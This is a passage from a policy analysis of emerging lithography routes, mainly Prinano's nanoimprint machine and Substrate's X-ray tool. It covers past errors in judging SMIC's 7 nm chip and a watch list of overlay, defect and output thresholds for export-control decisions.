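Prinano says its PL-SR machine leaves less than 10 nm of resist under the pattern, with a variation of under 2 nm. That result is useful, but it doesn't measure overlay, which is how accurately the machine aligns one layer with another. According to a DIGITIMES article reposted on SemiWiki, as of August 2025 Prinano was aiming to bring its alignment error below 10 nm, and eventually close to 1 nm. The error was presumably still above 10 nm then, and 10 nm is at least three times what SMIC's tightest wires allow.

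Prinano also reported "initial process validation" for memory, which could mean anything from a printed pattern to a working chip. It did not name the first buyer. Litra is the named customer for its second model, which helps because outsiders could buy and test Litra's photonic chips. Liu traces the claim of mass production at a tenth of the cost to Prinano's own WeChat account.

To judge the machines for AI processors, an analyst would still need:

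- overlay on a layer that a scanner printed
- fatal defects per cm², and how they increase as the template wears
- wafers per hour, and the number of wafers made so far
- the yield, and which DUV process the cost comparison uses

For photonics, Prinano has a named customer and claims steady output. For AI-grade logic, it has not yet shown adequate overlay.

### Substrate's X-ray machine

Substrate, the San Francisco start-up, gives more numbers. Its images show lines 12 nm wide with 24 nm spaces, which SemiAnalysis adds up to a pitch of 36 nm. SMIC's tightest wires have a smaller pitch, but the images are still impressive because the gap between line ends is only 13 nm and the machine needed one exposure. Substrate also printed vias at a 30 nm pitch.

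Substrate claims an overlay of 1.6 nm or better, but does not say whether that is for layers printed on one machine or on two. SemiAnalysis puts ASML's overlay error between different EUV machines at about 0.9 nm. Substrate also claims that line width varies by only 0.25 nm across a wafer, compared with 0.7 nm for a recent ASML scanner. SemiAnalysis notes that fabs cannot normally measure variation that small, so the figure means little until Substrate explains its method. It is also unclear whether Substrate's images show etched patterns or only resist.

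heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* points out that Substrate gives no wavelength, does not mention masks, and claims high acceleration without giving a value. Substrate also gives no figures for defects, wafers per hour or yield.

TrendForce's *U.S. Startup Substrate Unveils X-Ray Lithography to Rival ASML* (2025) reports Substrate's promise to cut the cost of an advanced wafer by about 90%, from $100,000 to about $10,000. SemiAnalysis also lists a claim of a 50% cut, but its own model of a 5 nm-class process gives 25% on the most favourable assumptions.

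Analysts disagree about whether to believe Substrate's claims. One at Fox Chapel Research likened the company to a fraud, citing its vague job advertisements, photographs of a laboratory without the usual equipment, and founders with no background in chips (Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized*). SemiAnalysis says its contacts consider the tool genuine, though it has worked with Substrate since 2022. Demonstrations took place at US national laboratories, according to IO+'s *Substrate emerges from stealth to take on ASML and TSMC*. The printed patterns are therefore probably real, and the critics' evidence is more relevant to whether the company can build a factory.

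*Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (Hutcheson, 2025) describes Substrate's achievement as part of one process step among thousands. Substrate plans to use its machines only in its own fabs, so it won't have tool orders to report. Analysts will have to look for test chips and paying chip customers instead.

### Mistakes in both directions

The best-known underestimate concerns SMIC. In 2022 TechInsights examined a chip from a Bitcoin-mining machine and concluded that SMIC had made it on a 7 nm process (*SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*). Until then, the most advanced SMIC process TechInsights had seen was 14 nm (*How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung*). The finding surprised many news outlets.

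Clarke argues in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that the chip need not have surprised people. People in the industry already knew that the chip designer Innosilicon had completed a design for SMIC's "nearly-7nm" process. The evidence was public, but only a physical chip convinced most outsiders.

The teardown left some doubt about whether SMIC had a full 7 nm process. Jones (2022) noted in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* that the transistor fins were further apart than on TSMC's 10 nm process, and that two other key pitches matched TSMC's. TechInsights thought the chip probably lacked the dense memory cells of a full 7 nm process. After comparing it further with TSMC's chips, TechInsights stood by the 7 nm label in *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*. That title is misleading because SMIC used ASML's immersion scanners,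 and a teardown measures only the pattern on the chip, not which machine printed it.

The chip also showed little about yield. Mining chips can be small, and at 1 defect per cm², 82% of 0.2 cm² dies would work, while almost no large AI processors would. Some observers later made the opposite mistake with Huawei's Kirin 9030, taking it for a 5 nm chip.

X-ray lithography is the clearest example of an overestimated technology because it advanced so far before companies gave it up. In Tech Monitor's *Why Oxford Instruments is much nearer the day*, the chairman of a European research programme recalled that engineers once expected ordinary lithography to stop at features of about 500 nm. In 1995 IBM installed a production prototype designed for later generations of memory, and *Overlay performance of 180 nm ground rule generation x-ray lithography aligner* (Flamholz, Fair and colleagues, 1997)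 reports tests of its accuracy. One supplier reported an overlay of 40 nm and promised 25 nm, but Semiconductor Digest notes that the 40 nm figure left out errors in the mask.

Ahn told Jo that China "created a buzz" a few years ago with a 193 nm scanner, but that he has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

### A watch list

These thresholds are judgements, based on the overlay, defect and capacity calculations for each route.

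| Route | Early sign | Finding that should change policy |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic immersion scanners | Mix-and-match overlay of 2.5 nm | 20 machines in steady use on 7 nm-class layers |
| Domestic EUV scanners | Working test memory | 30 wafers an hour for three months, with working logic |
| Self-assembly guided by DUV | Under 1 defect per cm² | Under 0.01 fatal defects per cm² over 1,000 wafers |
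| Nanoimprint | A volume memory product | Mix-and-match overlay of 2.4 nm, under 0.01 fatal defects per cm², and 1,000 templates a year |
| Electron beams | 10 µA of total current at 20 nm resolution | 50 machines, each cutting one layer of a wafer an hour |
| Accelerators and X-rays | Mix-and-match overlay of 2.5 nm | Working large logic dies from 1,000 wafers |

The template figure assumes two imprinted layers on 100,000 wafers a year, with each template lasting 200 wafers. For electron beams, a current of 10 µA can write a half-covered layer in about an hour at a dose of 100 µC/cm².

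An early sign would justify stricter licensing of parts and technical help for that route. A finding in the last column would justify a wider review, because withholding ASML's machines might soon stop limiting China's output. Officials would then need to decide how much to rely instead on controls on memory, inspection tools or finished chips. Tool orders alone should not trigger that review, because a fab may order domestic machines to meet China's quota and hardly use them.

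The most persuasive evidence would be a large Chinese AI processor, sold in quantity, that DUV multipatterning could not plausibly have made. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC could reach 164 million transistors per square millimetre with DUV, so a much denser chip without stacked logic would strongly suggest another method. Certain bends in the wires would be further evidence, since EUV and imprint can print bends that spacers cannot. But such a chip could take months to go into a product and reach a laboratory. Officials should not wait for a teardown if steady wafer output and template or resist orders already point to volume production.
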